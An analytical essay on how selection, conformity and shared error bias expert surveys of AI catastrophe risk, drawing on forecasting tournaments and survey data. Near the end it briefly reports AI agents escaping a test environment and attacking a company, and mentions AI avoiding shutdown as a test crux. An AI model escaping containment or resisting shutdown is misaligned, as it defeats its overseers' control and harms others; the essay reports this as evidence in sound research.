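Comparing readers with readers removes the u term. In the example, readers who joined average 22% and readers who stayed out average 5%, and this difference is entirely due to selection. Such a clean comparison is harder to find in practice because people choose how much to read. Those who are already worried may read more, and those who find the first article silly may stop there. In the 2025 survey, the least concerned AI experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts, which could be because learning about the concepts raises concern or because concerned people learn more about them.

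In the Harvard surveys, the same audience members answered before and after they heard an argument. This comes closer to measuring u, since each person's temperament is much the same both times. But it measures the effect only on people who chose to attend, shortly after they heard the argument, and it can't show whether they were right to change their views.

### Agreement that comes after entry

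People also influence each other once they have joined. Suppose that each entrant moves a fraction κ of the way towards the field's mean, m:

new estimate = (1 − κ)x_i + κm

The average of the new estimates is still m, because the estimates above m fall by as much in total as those below it rise. The selection bias, σλ(α), is therefore unchanged. Each person's distance from m is multiplied by 1 − κ, and so is the standard deviation.

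In the earlier field, the population is centred on 5%, σ is 1.5, and the most worried tenth join and average 42%. Suppose κ is 0.7 and an analyst tries to remove the selection bias. They know that a tenth joined and allow for the narrower spread that selection itself causes, but they don't know about the conformity, so they infer a σ of 0.45 instead of 1.5. They therefore subtract 0.79 from the average instead of 2.63, removing only 30% of the bias, and arrive at 25% instead of 5%.

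This answer would have been correct if the agreement had come first. If people in the wider population had already been close together when they chose their careers, with a σ of 0.45 around a centre of 25%, the most worried tenth would also average 42%. Surveys of the two fields would give the same average and standard deviation, although one field comes from a population centred on 25% and the other from one centred on 5%. Correlation reduces selection bias if it exists before people enter the field, because it leaves fewer private differences to select on, but it hides the bias if it arises later, because those differences have already affected who entered.

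The effect of conformity on the average depends on whom people move towards. If the entrants moved 70% of the way towards the average of everyone who might have joined, instead of towards each other, their own average would fall from 42% to 10%. If they moved 70% of the way towards a prominent colleague who says 90%, it would rise to 81%. Conformity leaves the average unchanged only when everyone's opinion has equal influence.

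### What experiments on social influence found

The best-known experiment on this closely matches the model. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. Each student gave five successive estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. Students saw no one else's answers for two of the questions, the group's average after each round for another two, and everyone's answers for the last two. They earned money for being close to the truth but not for agreeing with each other.

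Lorenz and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the estimates because some guesses were far too high. The true number of murders was 198. The ordinary average of the first guesses was 838, but their geometric mean, which is based on the average of the logarithms, was 174.

Seeing other people's answers strongly reduced the spread within groups but didn't significantly reduce the error of the group's average. The truth also ended up further from the middle of the answers. Lorenz and colleagues counted how many of the central answers it takes to enclose the truth, and under social influence it took about one more on each side. Students who saw others' answers also became more confident than those who saw none. An outsider who took the narrow spread as a sign of accuracy would have made much the same mistake as the analyst with κ = 0.7.

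The group averages did improve slightly, especially where students saw the average, but Lorenz and colleagues trace this to a quirk of the design. They showed students the arithmetic mean, which the few very high guesses had pushed far above most of the answers. Most students had guessed too low, so seeing the mean drew their guesses up towards the truth.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the individual students had gained. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, explain why this is compatible with the original result. In squared errors,

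error of the average = average individual error − spread

where the spread is the variance of the group's estimates. If everyone moves to the mean, the spread falls to zero and the error of the average stays put, so the average individual error must fall.

How much experts gain by moving to their group's mean depends on the size of their shared error. For the three experts with private errors of −1, 0 and +1, a shared error of 0.2 gives an average squared error of 0.71, and moving to the mean cuts it to 0.04. With a shared error of 2, moving to the mean cuts it only from 4.67 to 4. Conforming is a good way to get rid of private noise, but it does little for anyone whose error is mostly shared. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), replying to Farrell for the original team, warned of "a collective tunnel vision".

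Later experiments found more benefit from social influence. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that it reliably improved the group's average in decentralized networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) pooled several experiments and found that individuals' accuracy was significantly more likely to improve or stay the same than to get worse.

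*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the Zurich one, to find out why results differed. It models the estimate of a group influenced by a dominant member as a weighted average of that member's estimate and everyone's mean, the same formula as in the example of the colleague who says 90%. Such influence tended to help when the first estimates had a long tail of wild guesses, because the plain mean was poor, and to hurt when they were closer to a bell curve. Converting estimates to log-odds removes much of a long tail, so the case for following a dominant member is probably weaker for catastrophe estimates on that scale.

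None of this transfers easily to AI catastrophe. The experiments used questions with known answers, and the Zurich students were paid for accurate ones. Lorenz and colleagues presume that herding is stronger when there is no correct answer to check against. Improvement in the average also depends on better-informed people revising their estimates less than others do, and it is unclear whether that happens in a field where nobody has seen their estimate scored.

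Conformity can also distort a survey that reports the share of experts whose estimates are above a given threshold. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith found that a yes-or-no vote can become less accurate after people exchange estimates, even while the average estimate improves, because the majority tends to grow whether or not it is right. For example, of the experts who said 1.9%, 5% and 12.5%, two put the risk above 3%. If each moves 70% of the way to their mean, they say 3.8%, 5% and 6.6%. All three are then above 3%, even though their average is unchanged and they have learned nothing new about AI.

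### A dispute about memos

A survey from February 2026 led to a dispute about reading and conformity. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, had asked attendees to estimate the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment (the median was 25%) and to say which problems deserved more effort. One of the clearest results was support for more work on human takeovers that AI makes possible, such as one that establishes a permanent authoritarian state.

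A critic on the online forum where the results appeared objected that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, polled them, and then presented the answers as what leaders in AI safety think. The organisers' reading list included widely read memos that promoted AI-enabled takeover as a priority.

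The organiser who replied agreed with part of this. The agenda included talks on the subject, some of the most popular memos emphasised it, and some people answered the survey after reading them. But soon after the launch, the organisers had begun ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos on such risks did well, while some that the organisers had highlighted did less well. The organiser thought many attendees had probably answered the survey before engaging with the memos, but didn't have the full data.

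The critic's complaint combines two mechanisms. The first is selection, since the organizers' choice of whom to invite can favor people by the private parts of their estimates and by what they have already read. The second is the memos that everyone reads after accepting, which add to u_g and, unlike simple conformity, can move the group's average. The votes don't distinguish between these mechanisms, because attendees could have liked a memo because they already agreed with it or because it had just persuaded them. Comparing early survey answers with late ones would be more informative, though people who answer promptly may differ in other ways. The argument was also about priorities, and neither side offered evidence on whether the memos had changed anyone's estimate of catastrophe.

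### Reporting an independent impression

One response to after-entry conformity is to ask people for their independent impressions. *Independent impressions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines these as what you would believe if you weren't taking other people's beliefs into account. An independent impression may use other people's reasons, as far as you know them, but "not the mere fact that they believe what they believe". An all-things-considered belief may use both. The post's author tries to track the two kinds of belief separately, say which one they are reporting, and act on the all-things-considered one.

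The idea is older than the post. *Independent impression*, the forum's reference entry, traces it to a comment on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested the current name.

If entrants could remove all their deference to each other, their estimates would be as spread out as they were before they conformed, and the analyst could infer σ correctly. Even if entrants with κ = 0.7 undid only half of their movement toward each other, the analyst would remove 65% of the bias instead of 30%, and would arrive at 12% instead of 25%.

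People probably can't do this well. One commenter on *Independent impressions* worries that the two kinds of belief would mix, and another finds them hard to keep apart for long. In an exchange that the reference entry quotes, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether something he had just looked up in an encyclopedia counts as his impression, and whether it would if he only vaguely remembered looking it up long ago. A commenter on *EA Concepts*, a post on sharing impressions before credences, similarly points out that almost all information, such as the GDP of the United States, comes from outside. Most of what anyone knows about AI risk also comes from outside.

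Even a perfect independent impression keeps the errors a person absorbed from arguments. If a flawed article persuaded someone, its conclusion is part of their impression, because they are relying on its reasons rather than deferring to its author. Using independent impressions removes some of the correlation that comes from deference, but leaves c and u_g unchanged.

Asking for independent impressions doesn't remove selection either. If entrants have deferred only to each other, they average 42% whichever belief they report. If they have instead moved 70% of the way towards the average estimate of everyone who might have joined, their all-things-considered beliefs average 10%, while their independent impressions still average 42%. In that case, the impressions are better for estimating σ but worse for estimating the risk, so a survey should ask for both kinds of belief.

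## How much experts share: evidence from surveys and scored forecasts

Surveys give a rough value for σ. In the February 2026 survey for the Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. In log-odds, the middle half spans 1.8 units. The middle half of a bell curve spans about 1.35 standard deviations, so the standard deviation among these attendees is about 1.3.

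That is a wide spread for a meeting of people who already work on the problem. In the earlier example, where the field was the most worried tenth of a population with σ = 1.5, the standard deviation within the field was only 0.62. Either the real population has a much larger σ than 1.5 or, more plausibly, people attend such meetings for many reasons besides how high their estimates are. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so beliefs about timing account for only about 6% of the variance.

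AI researchers in general seem to disagree more. AI Impacts released the fourth round of its survey of them in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. The survey used three versions of a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Of the 1,489 people who answered across the three versions, 51% put the risk at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more.

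The distance from 10% to 25% is 1.10 units of log-odds. In a bell curve, 26% of people lie more than 0.64 standard deviations above the middle, so σ is about 1.7. A bell curve centred on 10% with that σ has an average probability of 18.3%. The survey's average was 18.2%, so the normal assumption fits the survey's average well. Working from these shares also avoids a problem with the usual formula for σ, in which a single answer of 0% or 100% makes the variance of the log-odds infinite. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers to the 2023 round ran from 0% to 100%.

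Neither value of σ measures the private part alone. Some of the spread comes from groups having read different arguments, and some from people understanding the question differently, which can lead them to give different numbers even if they expect the same events. One summit attendee didn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence on the future. Another asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

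### Questions that only look alike

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a group of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period.

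The panel estimated the chance of such a catastrophe from AI in two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the medians for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%. In answer to a separate question, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

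| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | The same | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, no scenario | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% |

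The two 10% figures don't show agreement, because they come from different questions. A permanent AI takeover that killed few people would count only for the AI researchers' question, while an AI-directed war that killed a billion people before civilisation recovered would count only for LEAP's. The panel's report also gives figures for catastrophe only under particular scenarios. Someone who expects progress between slow and rapid would presumably give a figure between 2% and 10%.

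The effect of wording is part of the shared error c, because everyone who answers the same question sees the same wording. Unlike an unnoticed flaw in an argument, wording has an effect that surveyors can measure, by randomly assigning people different versions of the question.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had 2,778 respondents and worded its extinction question in different ways. One version asked about "future AI advances" and another about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The second is narrower, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the answers should have been lower. But 51% of people put the narrower risk at 10% or more, compared with 47% for the broader one. The four-point difference could be due to chance. In a third version,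 similar to the first, the share was 41%.

The medians exaggerate these differences because people favour round numbers. The median was 5% for the broad version and 10% for the narrower one, a gap of 0.75 in log-odds. But the share of answers at 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, a shift of about 0.17 with σ = 1.7. The largest gap in that share between versions, from 41% to 51%, corresponds to about 0.43. Medians can also exaggerate changes over time. The median for the broad version doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the share at 10% or more across all three versions rose only from about 46.5% to 51%, which suggests a shift of about 0.2.

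The answer format had a larger effect. Every respondent also divided 100% between five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction given as an example of the worst. The average for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the average answer to the broad extinction question was 16.2%. For the five-way question, respondents had to assume that human-level AI will exist, which should have raised the first figure. People may give a danger a lower probability when they also have to give probabilities to four other outcomes.

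Wording greatly affects the dates experts give. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the dates to be close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why they aren't, and the gap remained in the 2024 round, when the dates were 2042 and 2098. For human-level performance on all tasks, the 50% date was also 17 years away among respondents who named a year for that chance, but 34 years away among those who gave probabilities for fixed years.

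When surveys differ in both wording and respondents, it is very hard to tell which caused a difference in the answers. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* averaged 50.5% before hearing the talk, against 16.2% for the 2023 researchers. Self-selection must explain some of that gap. But the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a free answer, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

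Errors can also enter when people report the results. In one early question, LEAP's members predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a rapid-progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario until a critic pointed out the difference. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel will choose the rapid scenario might still think that scenario very unlikely.

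Clear definitions reduce the spread that comes from experts reading a question differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries divided their probabilities between levels of severity. For each level, the organisers described in detail the physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss and harm to rights or democracy. That should lower σ, but if all the experts misjudged a level in the same way, their shared error would still affect c.

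### Experts who don't know the arguments

It is easy to overestimate how much AI experts in general have read in common. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how well they knew certain terms. His abstract says 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure counts only those who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it.

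| Concept | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue human values. Scalable oversight means ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to have AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The table probably overstates how many experts are unfamiliar with the arguments, because a person can know an argument without knowing its name. For example, 51% of the respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which is the main idea behind instrumental convergence.

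Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the concept of instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variance in that opinion. Of those who knew the concept, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of those who didn't. That difference matters, but many people who knew the argument still rejected its conclusion.

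He also randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts to read. Three warned about technology: a summary of alignment fears by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy that deals mostly with other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, served as a baseline. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and experts responded to Aschenbrenner's scenario much as they did to the magazine article.

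Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also a poor substitute for studying the literature for months. Testing whether thorough knowledge of the same arguments brings estimates together would require people who spend longer on them.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran such an experiment in April and May 2023 and published it as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested them.

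For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They also searched for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. Both sides could summarise each other's case well, but one commenter on the published summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's view left out that group's own first point, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

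| | Start | End | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.8 | 5.3 | −0.47 |

The gap closed by about 8%, and many participants said that even their small changes had nothing to do with the arguments. The remaining gap of 5.3 units is remarkably large, since it means the two medians still differed by a factor of about 200 in odds.

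The estimates also hardly changed over eight weeks. The organisers had picked people for holding opposite views, and if those views had been passing moods, they should have drifted back towards the middle. Their stability points to lasting differences in temperament, knowledge or method, and supports the assumption that whatever leads people into a field is still present when they answer a survey years later, though participants may also have remembered their first answers and wanted to look consistent. We can't use the experiment to estimate σ for any wider population, because the organisers chose the two groups for being far apart.

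The groups disagreed much less on other questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. This gap is 0.44 in log-odds, about a twelfth of the gap for existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the millennium. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned group expected this in 2045.

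The time limit and the definition changed together, so it's unclear how much of the convergence each explains. But the sceptics clearly think AI could do harm. They expect change to be slower, killing everyone to be difficult, and society to have time to respond.

The cruxes didn't help much either. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said they would respond more to demonstrations of this kind than to theory. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press account, describes how OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging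 Face, and how METR was among those who investigated. This incident is closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than any essay, though it isn't quite the finding that the crux specified. Surveying the same 22 people again would cost little.

### The same arguments with different weights

The two groups differed in how they judged evidence in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting.

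To put this in the notation, let a_k be the full strength of argument k in log-odds, and let w_ik be the fraction of it that person i accepts. If b_i is the person's estimate before hearing any of the arguments, then

x_i = b_i + Σ w_ik a_k

The average weight, w̄_k, contributes to the shared part, and each person's departure from it contributes to the private part:

e_i = (b_i − b̄) + Σ (w_ik − w̄_k) a_k

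Hearing the same argument can therefore make people disagree more. Suppose everyone starts at 1% and reads an argument with a full strength of 3 units. They accept 60% of it on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The centre moves up by 1.8 units, from 1% to 5.8%. The spread grows from zero to 0.9 units, which puts about two-thirds of people between 2.4% and 13%. All of this new variance is private, because it comes from differences in how much of the argument each person accepts.

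This qualifies the idea that shared reading protects a field from selection bias. A common reading list lowers σ only if people with very different initial views respond to it in similar ways. If people of one temperament find an argument decisive and people of another find it empty, selection can still bias the field.

When groups differ in their weights, the difference appears in the group term, where it looks the same as a difference in what they have read. In the collaboration, both sides had the same material for eight weeks, so most of the remaining 5.3 units probably reflects weights and starting points. Social influence may also contribute, since one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds.

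Either side's weights could be mistaken. One commenter on the summary argued that the concerned side has to use theory because it predicts a departure from history, while the sceptics can simply point to the record. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. The second commenter has a point, but assumes that a good record on ordinary questions is a reason to trust someone on AI catastrophe, which depends on how errors on the two kinds of question are related.

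### Measuring shared error on questions with answers

More answers to one unresolved question can't reveal τ, and adding a new kind of respondent doesn't help if the new respondents share the old errors. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports answers to the AI Impacts question from 241 language models by 33 developers. The 10% in the title is the same as the researchers' median in the 2024 round. But language models learn from human writing, which includes arguments about AI risk and probably reports of earlier surveys, so their answers are hardly an independent check.

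With many questions whose answers are known, τ becomes measurable. Call forecaster i's error on question q, on a suitable scale, c_q + e_iq. Multiply the errors of two forecasters on the same question:

(c_q + e_iq)(c_q + e_jq) = c_q² + c_q e_jq + c_q e_iq + e_iq e_jq

If the private parts are unrelated to each other and to c, the last three terms average to zero over many questions, leaving the average of c_q², which is τ². A single forecaster's average squared error is τ² + σ², so dividing the first average by the second gives ρ.

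This works if we know θ for each question. In practice we know only what happened, and luck in the outcome affects every forecaster's error. Suppose two people both correctly give a 30% chance of rain. If it rains, both are 70 points too low, and if it stays dry, both are 30 points too high. Their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither has made a mistake. Comparing forecasts with outcomes therefore exaggerates τ, because it counts unpredictable luck as shared error.

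The bias–information–noise model of Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, who used the example of the coin tosses, is a way around this. It assumes that a hidden quantity Z\* decides each event, which happens if Z\* is above zero. Z\* varies from event to event along a bell curve with variance 1. Each forecaster sees a distorted version, Z, and turns it into a probability. The model then splits the distortion as follows:

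- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z with Z\*
- noise = variance of Z − information

A forecaster with full information and no noise or bias would see Z\* and never be wrong. A forecaster with neither information nor noise would give the same answer every time.

Once the outcomes are known, a statistician can separate bias, information and noise in the forecasts. People are biased if they give an average probability of 40% to events that happen 30% of the time. They have information if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Noise is the variation in their forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes. Over a hundred rounds of the coin example, only the forecaster who saw the right toss would give answers that followed the results.

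Satopää and colleagues applied the model to four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training people in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, and identifying the best forecasters so that they could work together had each made forecasts more accurate. Noise reduction accounted for a good part of the improvement in all three cases, although one might have expected training to work mainly by removing bias and teams mainly by pooling information. There is evidently a lot of noise in the forecasts of even engaged people working on well-defined questions.

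The model's terms don't match τ and σ exactly. Bias in this model is an average over all questions, so a shared error that changes sign between questions can cancel out. Suppose half the questions are about AI and half are about climate, and everyone is one unit too low on the AI questions and one unit too high on the climate questions. The average bias is zero, but τ is 1, and nobody can correct anybody else. In the model, such errors appear in the covariance between different people's forecasts, along with the information they share.

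### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced almost exactly this pattern. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, tried to persuade each other, and predicted each other's answers. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025.

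AI progressed faster than both groups expected. The first three results below are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

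The four results weren't independent, because progress was faster than expected in all of them, so they are closer to one observation of a shared error than to four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' to about 1 in 500. An outcome with a probability of 8.6% does sometimes happen, and the evidence available in 2022 may not have justified a higher probability. But both groups underestimated progress on every benchmark, and the superforecasters, who had the better general record, underestimated it more.

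Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

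In these two cases, the superforecasters and the experts were both too optimistic. On a logarithmic scale, the superforecasters' errors were 0.51 for hydrogen and 3.47 for carbon capture, and the experts' were 0.76 and 4.09. The average error was two and a half times the difference between the groups for hydrogen and six times for carbon capture, so averaging the two groups would have left most of the error in place. However, these are among the largest surprises in the tournament and can't be taken as typical of all 38 questions.

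The private errors were substantial too. The median forecast was more accurate than the typical participant's by about one standard deviation. If everyone had made the same errors, the median would have been no better than anyone's own answer. The median still didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat one that assumed no change. According to the report, the algorithms did well partly because many of the questions chosen concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

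So the tournament shows errors of both kinds, but it gives only a rough estimate of τ. The 38 questions fell into about six subjects, such as bioweapons, carbon capture and AI benchmarks. If the shared error is about the same for every question in a subject, there are only about six independent values of c, not 38. Even if we knew those six values exactly, and they were normally distributed, the standard error of the variance estimated from them would be √(2/6), or 58%, of the variance.

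### From benchmarks to catastrophe

One could object that error correlations on benchmarks and energy prices are not evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, because benchmark and price questions cover only a few years, have clear outcomes, and resemble questions on which people regularly get feedback. Another result of the tournament supports this objection. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

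The accuracy score covers all the resolved questions, and on those the superforecasters and the experts (within their own fields) were almost equally good. On the AI benchmarks alone, the experts did better, and they were also more worried about AI. Grace and colleagues quote the tournament's median estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. An accuracy score based only on AI questions might therefore show some relation to risk estimates, but it would rest on very few independent events. A zero correlation between accuracy and risk estimates is relevant to whose estimates should get more weight, but it doesn't rule out an error that everyone shares on both kinds of question.

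We can trace at least one way for such an error to carry over into estimates of catastrophe. In LEAP's scenarios, the median expert's risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who holds those views, considers only these two scenarios, and gives rapid progress a 10% chance would put the overall risk at 2.8%. If the evidence actually supports a 40% chance of rapid progress, their estimate should be 5.2%. Underestimating the pace of AI has lowered it by 0.64 in log-odds, and everyone else who underestimates the pace will underestimate the risk for the same reason.

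But only a limited amount can carry over in this way. Even a person who was certain of slow progress when they should have been certain of rapid progress would be off by only 1.7 units. Any larger error has to come from the 2% and the 10% themselves, which reflect beliefs about what very capable AI would do and how society would respond. No benchmark tests these beliefs. Most of the disagreement the collaboration found was also about them, since both of its groups expected powerful AI this century.

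An analyst who borrows a value from scored questions must also decide which one to use. The options differ greatly if, for example, τ and σ are both 0.5 on near-term questions, so that ρ is 0.5, but σ for catastrophe is 1.5.

| Assumption about catastrophe estimates | τ | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error is the same size as on near-term questions | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Shared error grows in proportion to private differences | 1.5 | 0.50 |
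| Shared error grows more, for lack of feedback | 2.0 | 0.64 |

The first row seems the least likely to me, because feedback corrects shared mistakes as well as private ones, and forecasters get no feedback on catastrophe. Choosing between the other two rows means judging how far a whole field can be wrong together on a question that has never been resolved. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will improve the estimate of τ for the pace of AI, but will add much less evidence on whether AI would be dangerous once it arrived.

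## Correcting a field's average for selection

Selection raises the entrants' average by σλ(α), so an analyst who wants to undo it subtracts that amount:

corrected average = entrants' mean − σλ(α)

This gives θ + c, the average estimate of everyone who might have joined the field, not the benchmark θ, because the correction leaves the shared error c unchanged.

Suppose the most worried tenth of the eligible people join a field, σ is 1, and the entrants average 27%, or −0.99 in log-odds. For the top tenth λ is 1.755, and subtracting it gives a corrected average of −2.75, or about 6%. To make this correction, the analyst needs to know how widely the private parts varied before anyone entered, what share of eligible people entered, and what rule decided who did. A survey of the field doesn't supply any of these directly.

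### Finding the inputs

The entrants' spread is too small to use as σ. In this example their standard deviation is 0.41, and an analyst who used that figure would subtract 0.72 and get 15%. An analyst who knows that a tenth entered can correct for the narrowing and recover σ = 1, but only if the entrants' estimates haven't converged since they joined.

A survey of a wider group avoids that problem. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, a much wider group than the safety field, and checked for participation bias. The spread in surveys of this kind is about 1.7, but not all of that spread is private, and AI researchers are themselves a selected group. It would be better to ask students who haven't yet chosen a career for their estimates, then record who joins the field. This would supply all three inputs, though it would take years.

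The share who entered is hard to estimate because nobody keeps a list of the people who might have joined, but the correction isn't very sensitive to it. If the true share is 1% instead of 10%, λ rises from 1.755 to 2.665, and the corrected average falls from 6% to 2.5%. Doubling σ changes the corrected average more than this tenfold error does. *Semiparametric correction for endogenous truncation bias with Vox Populi based participation decision* (2019) proposes a way to estimate the share when the data cover only participants. In an auxiliary survey, experts say whether they expect people in their own reference group to take part, and the average of their yes-or-no answers serves as the group's share. For AI safety, one could ask researchers about the people they studied with.

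The entry rule matters because people also join for reasons unrelated to their estimates, which reduces the bias to rσλ(α), where r is the correlation between motivation and estimate. Heckman's work on sample selection suggests a way to measure this bias. *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022), a paper on statistical methods for genetic studies, describes his procedure in two steps. The first uses people's characteristics to predict who is in the sample, which gives each person a value of λ. The second regresses the outcome on those characteristics and λ, using only people whose outcomes are available. The procedure works best with an "instrument", something that affects whether people enter the sample but does not affect the outcome.

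Suppose a funder chooses cities at random and offers scholarships there to anyone who wants to work on AI safety. In cities without scholarships, a tenth of eligible people join and average 27%. In cities with them, three-tenths join and average 17%. The shared part, σ and r are the same in both kinds of city, so

difference between the averages = rσ(λ₁ − λ₂)

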